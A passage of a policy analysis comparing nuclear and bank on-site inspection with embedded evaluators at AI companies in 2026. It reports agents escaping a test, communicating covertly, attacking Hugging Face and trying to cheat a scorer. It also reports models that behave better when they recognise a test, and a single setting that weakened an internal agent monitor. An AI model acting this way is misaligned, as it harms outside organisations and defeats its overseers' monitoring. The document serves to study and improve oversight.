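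The calculation treats a newcomer as useless for a year and fully effective afterwards, but a new resident does useful work from the start and may question something the predecessor had stopped noticing. The second resident also knows the plant. More importantly, the table includes the benefit of long stays but not any loss of independence in the later years, which the limit is meant to prevent.

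It also assumes that everyone serves the full term. In 1997, residents had been at their sites for an average of 1.4 years, which suggests that a typical stay lasted roughly 2.7 years. One year of learning would take up more than a third of that, whatever the official limit. The NRC may therefore raise residents' experience more by persuading people to stay four or five years than by letting a few stay ten.

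### Rotation at banks

The OCC moves the examiner in charge of a large bank to a different bank every five years. Team leads, who run the smaller groups within a team, must change positions every ten years. According to GAO, a team lead could meet this requirement by spending ten years on a bank's credit risk and then ten more on the same bank's asset management. The deputy comptrollers above them, who each oversee several banks, do not have to rotate, though in 2018 they had held their posts for about three and a half years on average.

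The strictest limit applies to the examiner with the most authority over the bank. That makes sense if a bank mainly tries to win over whoever makes the decisions. It does less to keep lower-ranking examiners from adopting the outlook of the middle managers they can deal with for many years. GAO expected rotation to deter banks from courting examiners but did not measure whether it does.

Rotation can be easier for bank examiners than for nuclear inspectors because several of the largest banks have their headquarters in New York, where an examiner can change banks without moving house. A nuclear inspector usually has to move to another town. But rotation may lose just as much knowledge at a bank as at a plant. A new examiner in charge has to learn the bank's businesses and committees, and until then may depend more on its managers for explanations. That dependence can lead to capture, even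 if rotation reduces another cause of it.

### Jobs, loans and relatives

Federal law, at 12 U.S.C. 1820(k), imposes a one-year cooling-off period on senior examiners who leave their agency. During that year, anyone who served as a bank's senior examiner for at least two months of their last year at the agency may not take paid work from that bank or its parent company. The rule addresses the hope of a job by preventing the bank from offering an immediate reward.

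The cooling-off rule covers only examiners with broad, continuing responsibility for a bank, so most of the team can join the bank immediately. Senior examiners can still join a competing bank. An examiner who wants a career in banking may want the whole industry to see them as reasonable, and a one-year ban on joining one bank does little to weaken that incentive. GAO warned that stricter limits could reduce the number of people willing to work for a regulator. Research on regulators' careers does not isolate the effect of the cooling-off period, so the value of the rule remains a matter of judgement.

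Other rules cover interests that examiners already have. OCC employees generally may not own bank shares. An examiner who used to work at a bank may not supervise it for two years. An examiner whose spouse works for any part of a banking group may not supervise any of it, and one who takes out a new home loan from a bank may not supervise that bank until the loan is repaid. These rules address self-interest and, in the case of relatives and former employers, personal loyalty. They also keep examiners from supervising banks they may understand well.

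GAO analysed 3,622 decisions to exclude OCC staff from particular banks between 2011 and 2017. Of these, 417 concerned people with a pension from a bank. Ethics officials had narrowed the normal exclusion in 47 of those cases and left no explanation in 32, so a later reviewer could not tell whether they had good reasons.

### A second opinion

People outside the team can question conclusions that the whole team accepts. The OCC's layers of review limit what a single sympathetic examiner can do, but they also give the bank more people to try to influence. Six of the 69 staff GAO interviewed said that some senior managers preferred to deal with a bank's concerns themselves and might not tell the examiners. Banks have a reason to approach senior managers, since some bankers earn bonuses for avoiding formal criticism from the OCC.

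The OCC has one safeguard against pressure from above. An examiner who cannot resolve a disagreement with the team's leaders can appeal to the OCC's ombudsman, who reports to the Comptroller and can investigate independently. Examiners must give their names when they appeal. OCC policy forbids managers to retaliate, but a junior examiner may still worry that appealing will hurt their career.

Horizontal examinations, which compare several banks, make a team less dependent on one bank's explanations. If a bank says that all its competitors use a certain model, supervisors who have examined those competitors can check the claim. These examinations take staff away from work on individual banks, and they are less useful if all the banks make the same mistake. The evidence that they help is mainly the judgement of the foreign supervisors who reviewed the OCC.

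The evidence is better for having two agencies examine the same bank. Comparing federal and state ratings exposed leniency that neither agency's own records would have revealed, though having two agencies did not eliminate it. A second agency duplicates work, and the two may fail to share their plans, as happened at JPMorgan.

At nuclear plants, the closest thing to a second agency is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which plant owners set up after Three Mile Island. It sends teams to evaluate plants, and new resident inspectors read its latest report. But the institute belongs to the industry, so independent second opinions come mostly from the NRC's visiting specialists.

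## What can outside evaluators inside AI companies see and publish?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI for the first time let outside researchers work in their offices to assess their internal systems. These embedded evaluators work for independent research organisations and, unlike NRC inspectors and bank examiners, have no legal right to be there. Each company decides whom to admit, and a private agreement sets out what the evaluators may examine and publish.

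### Testing the finished model

Outside testers used to work remotely. Shortly before releasing a model, a company gave them access to a finished or nearly finished version, and they sent it tasks and recorded what it did. This shows what the model can do for its users but reveals little about what happens inside the company before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why such tests are not enough. Staff use new models long before release, so a model can do harm before any outsider sees it. The danger also depends on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitors cover every AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself). And models increasingly recognise tests, so they may behave better during them.

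Apollo, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, had a stake in the argument because it wanted to do this work itself, but some evidence supported its case. Anthropic gave it an early version of the model Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo reported that it could not properly assess the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intended, partly because the model was aware of being tested. Remote testers can also miss a late change. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, could not verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the public had only OpenAI's word that they worked, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out.

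METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to avoid some of these limits by assessing companies instead of single models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether agents working inside AI companies could have started operating on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review unpublished evidence about how the companies controlled their agents. The companies approved which unpublished evidence could appear in the report but had no editorial control, according to METR.

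### Three weeks at Anthropic

In one part of that exercise, a METR researcher spent three weeks on site at Anthropic in March 2026, trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's own agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer's internal systems.

The researcher found several weaknesses unknown to Anthropic. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence that being inside helped. But this was one person examining part of one safeguard. METR's account also mentions no test of how Anthropic's staff respond when a monitor raises an alarm, and an alarm is of little use if nobody reviews it in time.

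### Six days at OpenAI

The next assessment followed an emergency in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly behind the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so outsiders who tested only models about to be released would not have seen it.

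OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the arrangement in unusual detail. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood had planned a single two-day visit to OpenAI at the end of July, but they worked there for six days in all. OpenAI invited them back in early August, after they had questioned how it had put the data together, and again in mid-August to give them more complete data. On the last visit they learned that a term they had taken for a project phase was part of an agent's name. They might have published that mistake if they had left after two days.

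OpenAI gave the three researchers about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Most seemed to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat. The researchers could not read that much material themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable". Charnock and colleagues note that the researchers also could not question the main model involved or look directly at infrastructure data.

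The agreement also limited what the investigation covered. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists what it left out, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. Almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had disclosed that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July, but the investigators did not examine either. They gave the public an independent account of what the agents did in the worst week. Readers who wanted to know whether OpenAI had since fixed the problem still had to rely on OpenAI and the advisers it had hired.

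Both reports came out on 26 August. OpenAI's was 37 pages long and the independent one was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR and Redwood had the right to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other nonpublic information. Their private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version. METR stated at the top that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

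METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. It also disclosed that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. The researchers wrote that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their main claims. An examiner at the New York Fed similarly worried that pressing Goldman Sachs too hard would make it less open. Because METR disclosed the pressure, readers can allow for it, though they cannot tell which sentences it changed.

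A METR employee and a Redwood employee later spent three weeks testing the systems that monitor OpenAI's internal agents. METR reported on 22 October that they also found several new weaknesses.

### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development and promising outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). He said Anthropic was making the commitment unilaterally. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to his company's systems.

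Several days after pledging to let in outside evaluators, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had told TechCrunch which ones it would admit, when they would start, what they could examine or what they could publish, according to *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report. Evaluators welcomed the offer but wanted to know whether they would be real watchdogs or contractors working on the companies' terms.

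The AI Evaluator Forum, a body that sets standards for outside assessments of AI, answered on 18 September with an open letter. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) described it as a list of conditions for the companies to meet. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five:

- Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find.
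- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. They should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter, and the company should have only a limited time to request redactions, for a short list of reasons such as security and privacy.
- The company should not be able to punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.
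- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. The company may withhold sensitive data about its customers and other third parties.

More than 100 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The chief executive of Transluce, a non-profit that soon afterwards became one of OpenAI's evaluators, also signed in a personal capacity. Some signatories stood to benefit from the access they were requesting, which is a reason to examine the list critically. But most of the conditions would restrict evaluators as well as the company, because they rule out lucrative side business and require evaluators to publish their methods.

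Charnock and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, reached similar conclusions in more practical detail. They want evaluators to receive any information they ask for unless the company gives them a specific reason for refusing. They also want assessments to run continuously and evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

They expect companies to worry most about trade secrets, because someone who works in the building will overhear conversations and see screens that have nothing to do with the assessment. Their proposed safeguards include company-owned laptops, separate rooms, checks on what evaluators take away, and cooling-off periods before evaluators can join a competitor. They also note that working on site can be safer for the company than remote testing, which may require exposing passwords and sensitive parts of a model over the internet.

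OpenAI published its expectations for outside assessment on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they included four areas to assess and seven principles, one of which gave the company time to fix problems before evaluators published them. Allowing this time is sensible when a report could help someone attack a system, but without a firm deadline it can also delay bad news.

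### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November 2026. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

| Organisation | What it will examine | What OpenAI will let it use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safeguards, and whether anyone could detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, test results, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers |
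| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | Saved versions of the model, records of its training and testing, and monitoring records, all from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
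| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training, to help monitor and correct it | Model internals, which it will analyse with its own software |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for success. The model can learn to cheat for the reward and may later stop showing signs of cheating. Evaluators may be able to see when the cheating began if they can compare saved versions of the model, but not if they see only the finished version.

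Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. If all six work full-time, that is about 500 working days in total, compared with 18 for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Transluce's shorter pilot was due to start in early December and last six weeks. Transluce intends to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment, but the two sides have not settled the details.

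In its planned work on the chosen training run, METR can set its own priorities, subject to agreed limits on access and security. It has also reached a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitors again.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the working conditions. The evaluators sit in a temporary workspace at OpenAI and use its devices. OpenAI pays for the computing but does not pay Transluce or its staff. OpenAI must approve each evaluator in advance and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access as the work proceeds, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

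If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, Transluce can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted report. Transluce can therefore take a finding past managers who want to suppress it, though the committee is still part of the organisation being assessed.

The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods for evaluators. These matter most for Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the results to improve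 their models. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but the public should not count it as an independent check in the same way as METR's or Transluce's work.

The four scopes concentrate on how models behave and whether OpenAI's tests and monitors detect that behaviour. None centres on whether the barriers around internal agents would stop an agent that persistently tried to escape, and the Hugging Face attack began with such an escape. Charnock and colleagues consider those barriers one of the three most important subjects for embedded assessment, but they knew of no trial in which outsiders had tested them. They suggest that companies may be reluctant to allow such tests because the details would be so useful to an attacker.

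### What the evaluators may publish

Apollo plans two public reports, one on what training encourages models to do and the other on testing, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the missing material affects its conclusions and list questions it could not assess.

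Transluce also has editorial control, but under tighter restrictions. OpenAI can request redaction of intellectual property "and other non-public information", a much broader category than the short list in the Forum's letter. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Evaluators went inside these companies largely because internal models can be dangerous before release, and an internal prototype was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found that OpenAI's alignment tests worked on released models but failed on an internal one, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee but not the public.

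Under a separate rule in its agreement, Apollo may publish something based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that colleagues had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitor's records and publish what it found. Without such records, it would need OpenAI to attest to the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to attest to something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

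Careful evaluators would look for confirmation anyway, because one employee can be mistaken or hold a grudge. The rule may matter little for technical facts, since computers keep records, but it matters more for things that leave no record, such as a feeling among staff that managers don't want to hear about problems. David Beim learned about the fear inside the New York Fed mainly by interviewing people, and under a rule like this he would have needed the bank's agreement to publish what they told him.

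### Is this employee-like access?

Before OpenAI's announcement, Transluce wrote that the pilot offers information that outside evaluators have not generally had, but is "not comparable" to employee-like access.

Critics point especially to the limits on whom evaluators can talk to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and asked readers to imagine being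 an employee who could talk only to approved colleagues and had no Slack.

This objection is stronger against the word "employee-like" than against the programme itself. An evaluator with a fixed list of questions can answer many of them from models, transcripts and test results. Talking to staff and reading their messages would help the evaluator find questions that nobody thought to list. Reading the company's Slack would also expose much that is unrelated to safety, including personal matters and commercial plans, so some limit is reasonable. But OpenAI could have let evaluators search the channels of the teams they were assessing, or let any employee contact them in confidence.

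Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible organisations for valuable work, but that the result does not meet the commitment Altman made in September. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling promises under what he calls the White House Accord, which he finds plausible, but did not mention Altman's pledge. He thinks this omission may be a sign that the company is retreating from that stronger promise, though he hopes the pilots will lead to its fulfilment. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable.

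OpenAI defends the arrangement as a beginning. The company told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said evaluators were getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" that its researchers use. OpenAI also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting statements from the company about things they learn informally.

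Some of this is fair, since the agreements go well beyond the remote tests of a year earlier, and both Apollo and Transluce can tell the public what they were not allowed to see. But the Forum had published its minimum conditions two months before the announcement, so OpenAI had a proposed standard to work from. OpenAI's plans to expand the access are only intentions, and Transluce's return visit in 2027 will be an early test of them.

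### Will employees talk?

The approved list matters more because OpenAI had already dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". It announced the dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 9 October 2026, five weeks before the agreements. The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

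The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

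Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals show the danger of relying on AI companies to supervise themselves. Koch, who helps whistleblowers in the industry, sides with the researchers. An outsider can't tell from the public statements who is right. A company has good reason to control details of its security weaknesses, and an employee can break a sensible rule while doing useful work. But the company can also enforce such a rule selectively against people it finds inconvenient.

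What employees believe happened may matter to the evaluators as much as what did happen. METR is now one of the four organisations assessing OpenAI, and any employee who speaks to its researchers will know that a former colleague says he lost his job over a dispute about contact with METR. The approved list could reassure some employees because it makes clear which conversations the company permits. It doesn't help an employee who is not on the list and has something uncomfortable to report, because the evaluators would have to involve OpenAI before hearing the details. That employee may decide to say nothing, leaving the evaluators unaware of what they had missed.

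### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the rest

Amodei's promise of permanent access goes further than OpenAI's pilots, which last weeks or months. As with the pilots, its value will depend on terms such as who chooses the evaluators and who decides what they may publish. Since the pledge, METR has published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The October review covered misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings, and the November review covered the risks of using AI to automate AI research. According to NPR, the November findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself. Outsiders can evidently influence the debate by checking a company's report, but that is a narrower task than the one Amodei described.

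Other companies have committed to less. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for embedded evaluators, according to Charnock and colleagues, and the Forum's letter also cites a post by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Google and Meta gave METR access to internal models for its exercise in February and March. METR carried out a second round of risk assessment between August and October, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

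Other AI companies besides OpenAI face the danger that led to these arrangements. Anthropic has disclosed three incidents in which internal models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, and in August 2026 NPR reported that a Meta model had compromised another company's systems during a test. In each case, a faulty test set-up had left a model connected to the internet when it should have been isolated. An outsider testing the finished model remotely would have had no reason to examine that set-up.

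## Could evaluators inside AI companies work as resident inspectors do?

Evaluators already work inside the AI companies they assess, and Anthropic has more of them than a typical nuclear plant has resident inspectors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who use Anthropic's equipment and workspace. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

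Access alone does not give embedded evaluators a resident inspector's authority. The NRC can order a plant's owner to fix a serious problem that an inspector finds, but an AI company decides for itself what to do about one that an embedded evaluator finds.

### The three arrangements compared

| | Resident inspectors | On-site bank examiners | Embedded evaluators in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal regulation | Federal statute | Private agreement with the company |
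| Who chooses them | The NRC | The bank regulator | The company; OpenAI also approves individuals |
| Who pays them | The NRC | The bank regulator | Varies; Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI |
| Length of stay | Up to ten years at one plant | Up to five years for an OCC examiner in charge | Six weeks (Transluce) or four months (Apollo) at OpenAI; Anthropic has promised permanent access |
| Access | Wherever plant employees may go, without warning | All the bank's affairs; examiners can question officers under oath | What the company agrees to; OpenAI decides on further requests |
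| Standard applied | The plant's licence, safety rules and a scale of accident risk | Capital and other rules, plus judgement about safety | No common standard; often the company's own safety claims |
| Power to compel | The NRC can fine the owner or shut the plant | The regulator can lower ratings, issue orders and remove officials | None |
| Publication | Most inspection reports | Formal orders, but not ratings or most findings | Public reports, after the company's redactions |

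The law requires some outside checks on AI companies. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois law, SB 315, under which large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models. These duties resemble a yearly audit more than a continuous presence inside the company, and under the Illinois law the developer still picks its auditor.

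A company's veto over individual evaluators has a precedent in international nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Each inspector needs the country's consent, a rule meant partly to protect industrial secrets. But an American plant owner cannot veto a resident inspector, and a company that can reject individual evaluators may be tempted to reject those it finds difficult.

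Publication matters more to embedded evaluators than to bank examiners. An examiner can work in secret because the regulator can punish the bank. An evaluator has no regulator to turn to, so an unfavourable report is the main thing a company has to fear. Amodei said in September that evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

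The companies reasonably feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. But a person who knew about past dealings with the companies told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. If a company uses such a right broadly, its evaluators lose most of their influence.

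### How much work do they do?

Person-months, the number of people multiplied by the months they work, roughly measure effort. These figures assume full-time work and ignore holidays.

| Team | People | Time | Person-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR researcher at Anthropic, March 2026 | 1 | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| METR and Redwood researchers at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | 3 | 6 days | 0.9 |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | 24 |
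| Resident inspectors at a typical plant | 2 | 1 year | 24 |
| METR at Anthropic, if all six stay a year | 6 | 1 year | 72 |
| Federal Reserve team at a very large bank | 15–20 | 1 year | 180–240 |

Apollo's pilot therefore involves as much work as two residents do in a year. Bank teams are much larger. Including its risk specialists, the average New York Fed team in 2014 had about 22 people, who would supply 264 person-months a year.

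Apollo's team leaves after four months, whereas a plant's two residents work there all year, every year, and supply 120 person-months over five years. A new resident needs one to two years to get to know a plant fully, and by that standard Apollo's people would leave while still learning. They may learn faster, though, because they are studying one subject and already know the field.

Residents can also call on the NRC's specialists, risk analysts and managers. Embedded evaluators can call only on a small organisation and on AI agents, which can read far more than people but also make mistakes.

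More effort does not guarantee a better result either. The OCC's roughly 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase supplied about 780 person-months a year, yet they failed to follow up reports that a trading office was breaching its risk limits. Staffing figures are useful mainly for showing when a team is too small for a job. For example, one person working for three weeks could not supervise a company, though they could test part of one safeguard.

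### Proposals for permanent oversight

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes something close to bank supervision. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the company accepted government supervision. Supervisors would receive regular reports and could demand more information, interview employees and sit in on internal meetings. At first they might mostly spread good safety practices from one company to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a model's release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke the company's licence.

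The argument for supervision is that governments don't yet know enough about advanced AI to write detailed rules that will last, but may act too late if they wait until they know enough. Supervisors can learn from what they see and respond without waiting for a new rule. They can also find out about models that a company uses internally and has not announced.

Wills accepts that this freedom could let supervisors act arbitrarily, leave companies unsure how to comply, and lead hackers to target the supervisors for companies' secrets. In his 2025 paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he therefore says governments should use supervision only if no other kind of regulation would work, the goal is important enough to justify giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve it.

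He thinks AI meets all three conditions. The third condition is the hardest to establish, because supervisors need the expertise to recognise a danger and the will to act on it. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had broad access and strong powers, but they moved too slowly.

Evaluators could do all of this without being based at the company. British bank supervisors work from their own offices, and most of the evidence about an AI company is on computers, as it is at a bank. On this view, the essentials are a right to information at any time, a steady flow of it, and a team that knows one company well. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so a government could afford such a team for each.

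There is still a good case for evaluators to work on site at an AI company, mainly because of security. Charnock and colleagues warn that an attacker who got hold of a remote evaluator's access might steal a model or remove its safety controls. Resident inspectors have to be at the plant to see the equipment, but evaluators go to the office because the secrets they need to see shouldn't leave it. Being there also makes it easier to ask follow-up questions.

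Charnock and colleagues also set out what should happen after evaluators report a problem. The company would make a senior employee responsible for the response and publish which recommendations it will adopt. Evaluators would take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body. As the system matures, they would go to a government agency if the company's own procedures had failed. Unlike the NRC's Action Matrix, this process doesn't tie specific consequences to findings. Unless a law backs the process, the agency might be able to do little more than make requests of the company.

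A government could also require companies to admit independent evaluators, and then use the evaluators' reports. Few officials have the necessary expertise, while organisations such as METR already know the companies and their technology. The arrangement would also keep political appointees out of private companies' daily work. But the evaluators would only supply information, and someone in government would have to decide what to do with it. The government would still need some experts of its own to judge whether the evaluators were doing good work.

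### A company's proposal for a law

The head of one of the companies now wants a legal requirement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five elements that he thinks effective legislation should contain:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- measures to pace the development of the most advanced AI

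Anthropic has an interest in such a law, because it has already promised to admit evaluators and the law would require its rivals to do the same. Charnock and colleagues point out that a voluntary system can penalise the companies that cooperate. Evaluators may uncover something embarrassing or legally damaging at a company that lets them in, a risk that other companies can avoid by refusing. A law would remove that disadvantage. It could also help established companies if the requirements were too expensive for smaller competitors, which is the strong form of capture that David Beim described. Lawmakers could reduce that danger by applying the rules only to the most capable models.

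AI legislation has largely stalled in Congress, where Republicans have followed President Trump in resisting regulation. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and that their leaders have called for a bill. The White House may still oppose them. For some time, evaluators will probably have to rely on what companies agree to.

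### What makes AI companies harder to oversee

A resident inspector can compare what happens at a plant with the terms of its licence, and the NRC can estimate how much a fault raised the chance of damage to the reactor core. Nobody can make a similar calculation for an AI model. Even tests for particular kinds of bad behaviour can fail. Charnock and colleagues mention an Anthropic model, "Hacker-Opus", that was strongly inclined to take part in a simulation of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's automated tests had not detected that it was severely misaligned.

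Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that evaluators without an agreed standard can test a company's safety claims. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that Apollo will examine at OpenAI. In plain terms, they are that training did not encourage models to undermine their safeguards, that models do not try to do so in demanding tests, that they have not tried during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

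This resembles how bank supervisors check whether a bank controls its own risks, and it has a similar weakness. A company may avoid making claims it expects to fail testing, or make them so narrow that they cover little of the real danger. Evaluators therefore need a say in which claims they test.

Evaluators need not wait for a standard before starting work, though the lack of one is a reason to expect less from them. The NRC posted its first resident inspectors more than 20 years before it introduced its present oversight process in 2000, although those inspectors already had licences and detailed rules to enforce. Wills argues that supervision is especially useful while regulators are still learning which rules they need.

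AI companies also change much faster than power plants. A pump that a resident inspected last year is usually still the same pump, but an AI company keeps retraining its models, connecting them to new tools and changing what they may do, so an evaluator's knowledge can soon be out of date. Bank regulators set up standing teams because derivatives trading moved so fast, and the same reasoning supports continuous oversight of AI companies. There is less reason, though, to keep the same evaluator in place for many years, because less of what they learned at the start will still apply.

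Even quarterly reports would be slow for an attack that unfolds within days, so Charnock and colleagues also want targeted investigations after serious incidents. Evaluators already working at the company could start these sooner, since they would know its systems and have legal agreements in place.

The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. If five leading companies each admitted six full-time evaluators, they would need 30, a fifth of the NRC's 150 or so residents. It would be hard to find even 30 people who understand advanced AI well enough and don't already work for the companies. Few organisations can do the job, and those that can may have to take staff away from research and from testing models before release. METR, for example, has a team at Anthropic, agreements for further work at OpenAI and a series of company risk reports to review.

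Rising demand should bring in more evaluators over time, but perhaps not quickly enough. Wills thinks governments can attract some experts despite lower pay because they can offer the chance to make important decisions. Independent evaluators can't offer that while they have no power over companies. Clear, repeatable tests would let less experienced people do part of the work. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that such tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. In 1979, GAO's auditors warned the NRC not to fill its new posts with untrained inspectors, and an AI company could likewise end up hosting many evaluators who don't know what to look for.

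Many of the people with the relevant knowledge belong to the same small research community as the companies' safety staff. Apollo Research states in its announcement of the pilot that it had already worked with OpenAI on several research projects, including one on training models not to scheme against their developers. That closeness has advantages. METR's researcher at Anthropic found that changing a single software setting could mislabel the activity of internal agents, making the monitoring system much less likely to check it. Someone with little knowledge of such systems would probably not have thought to try this.

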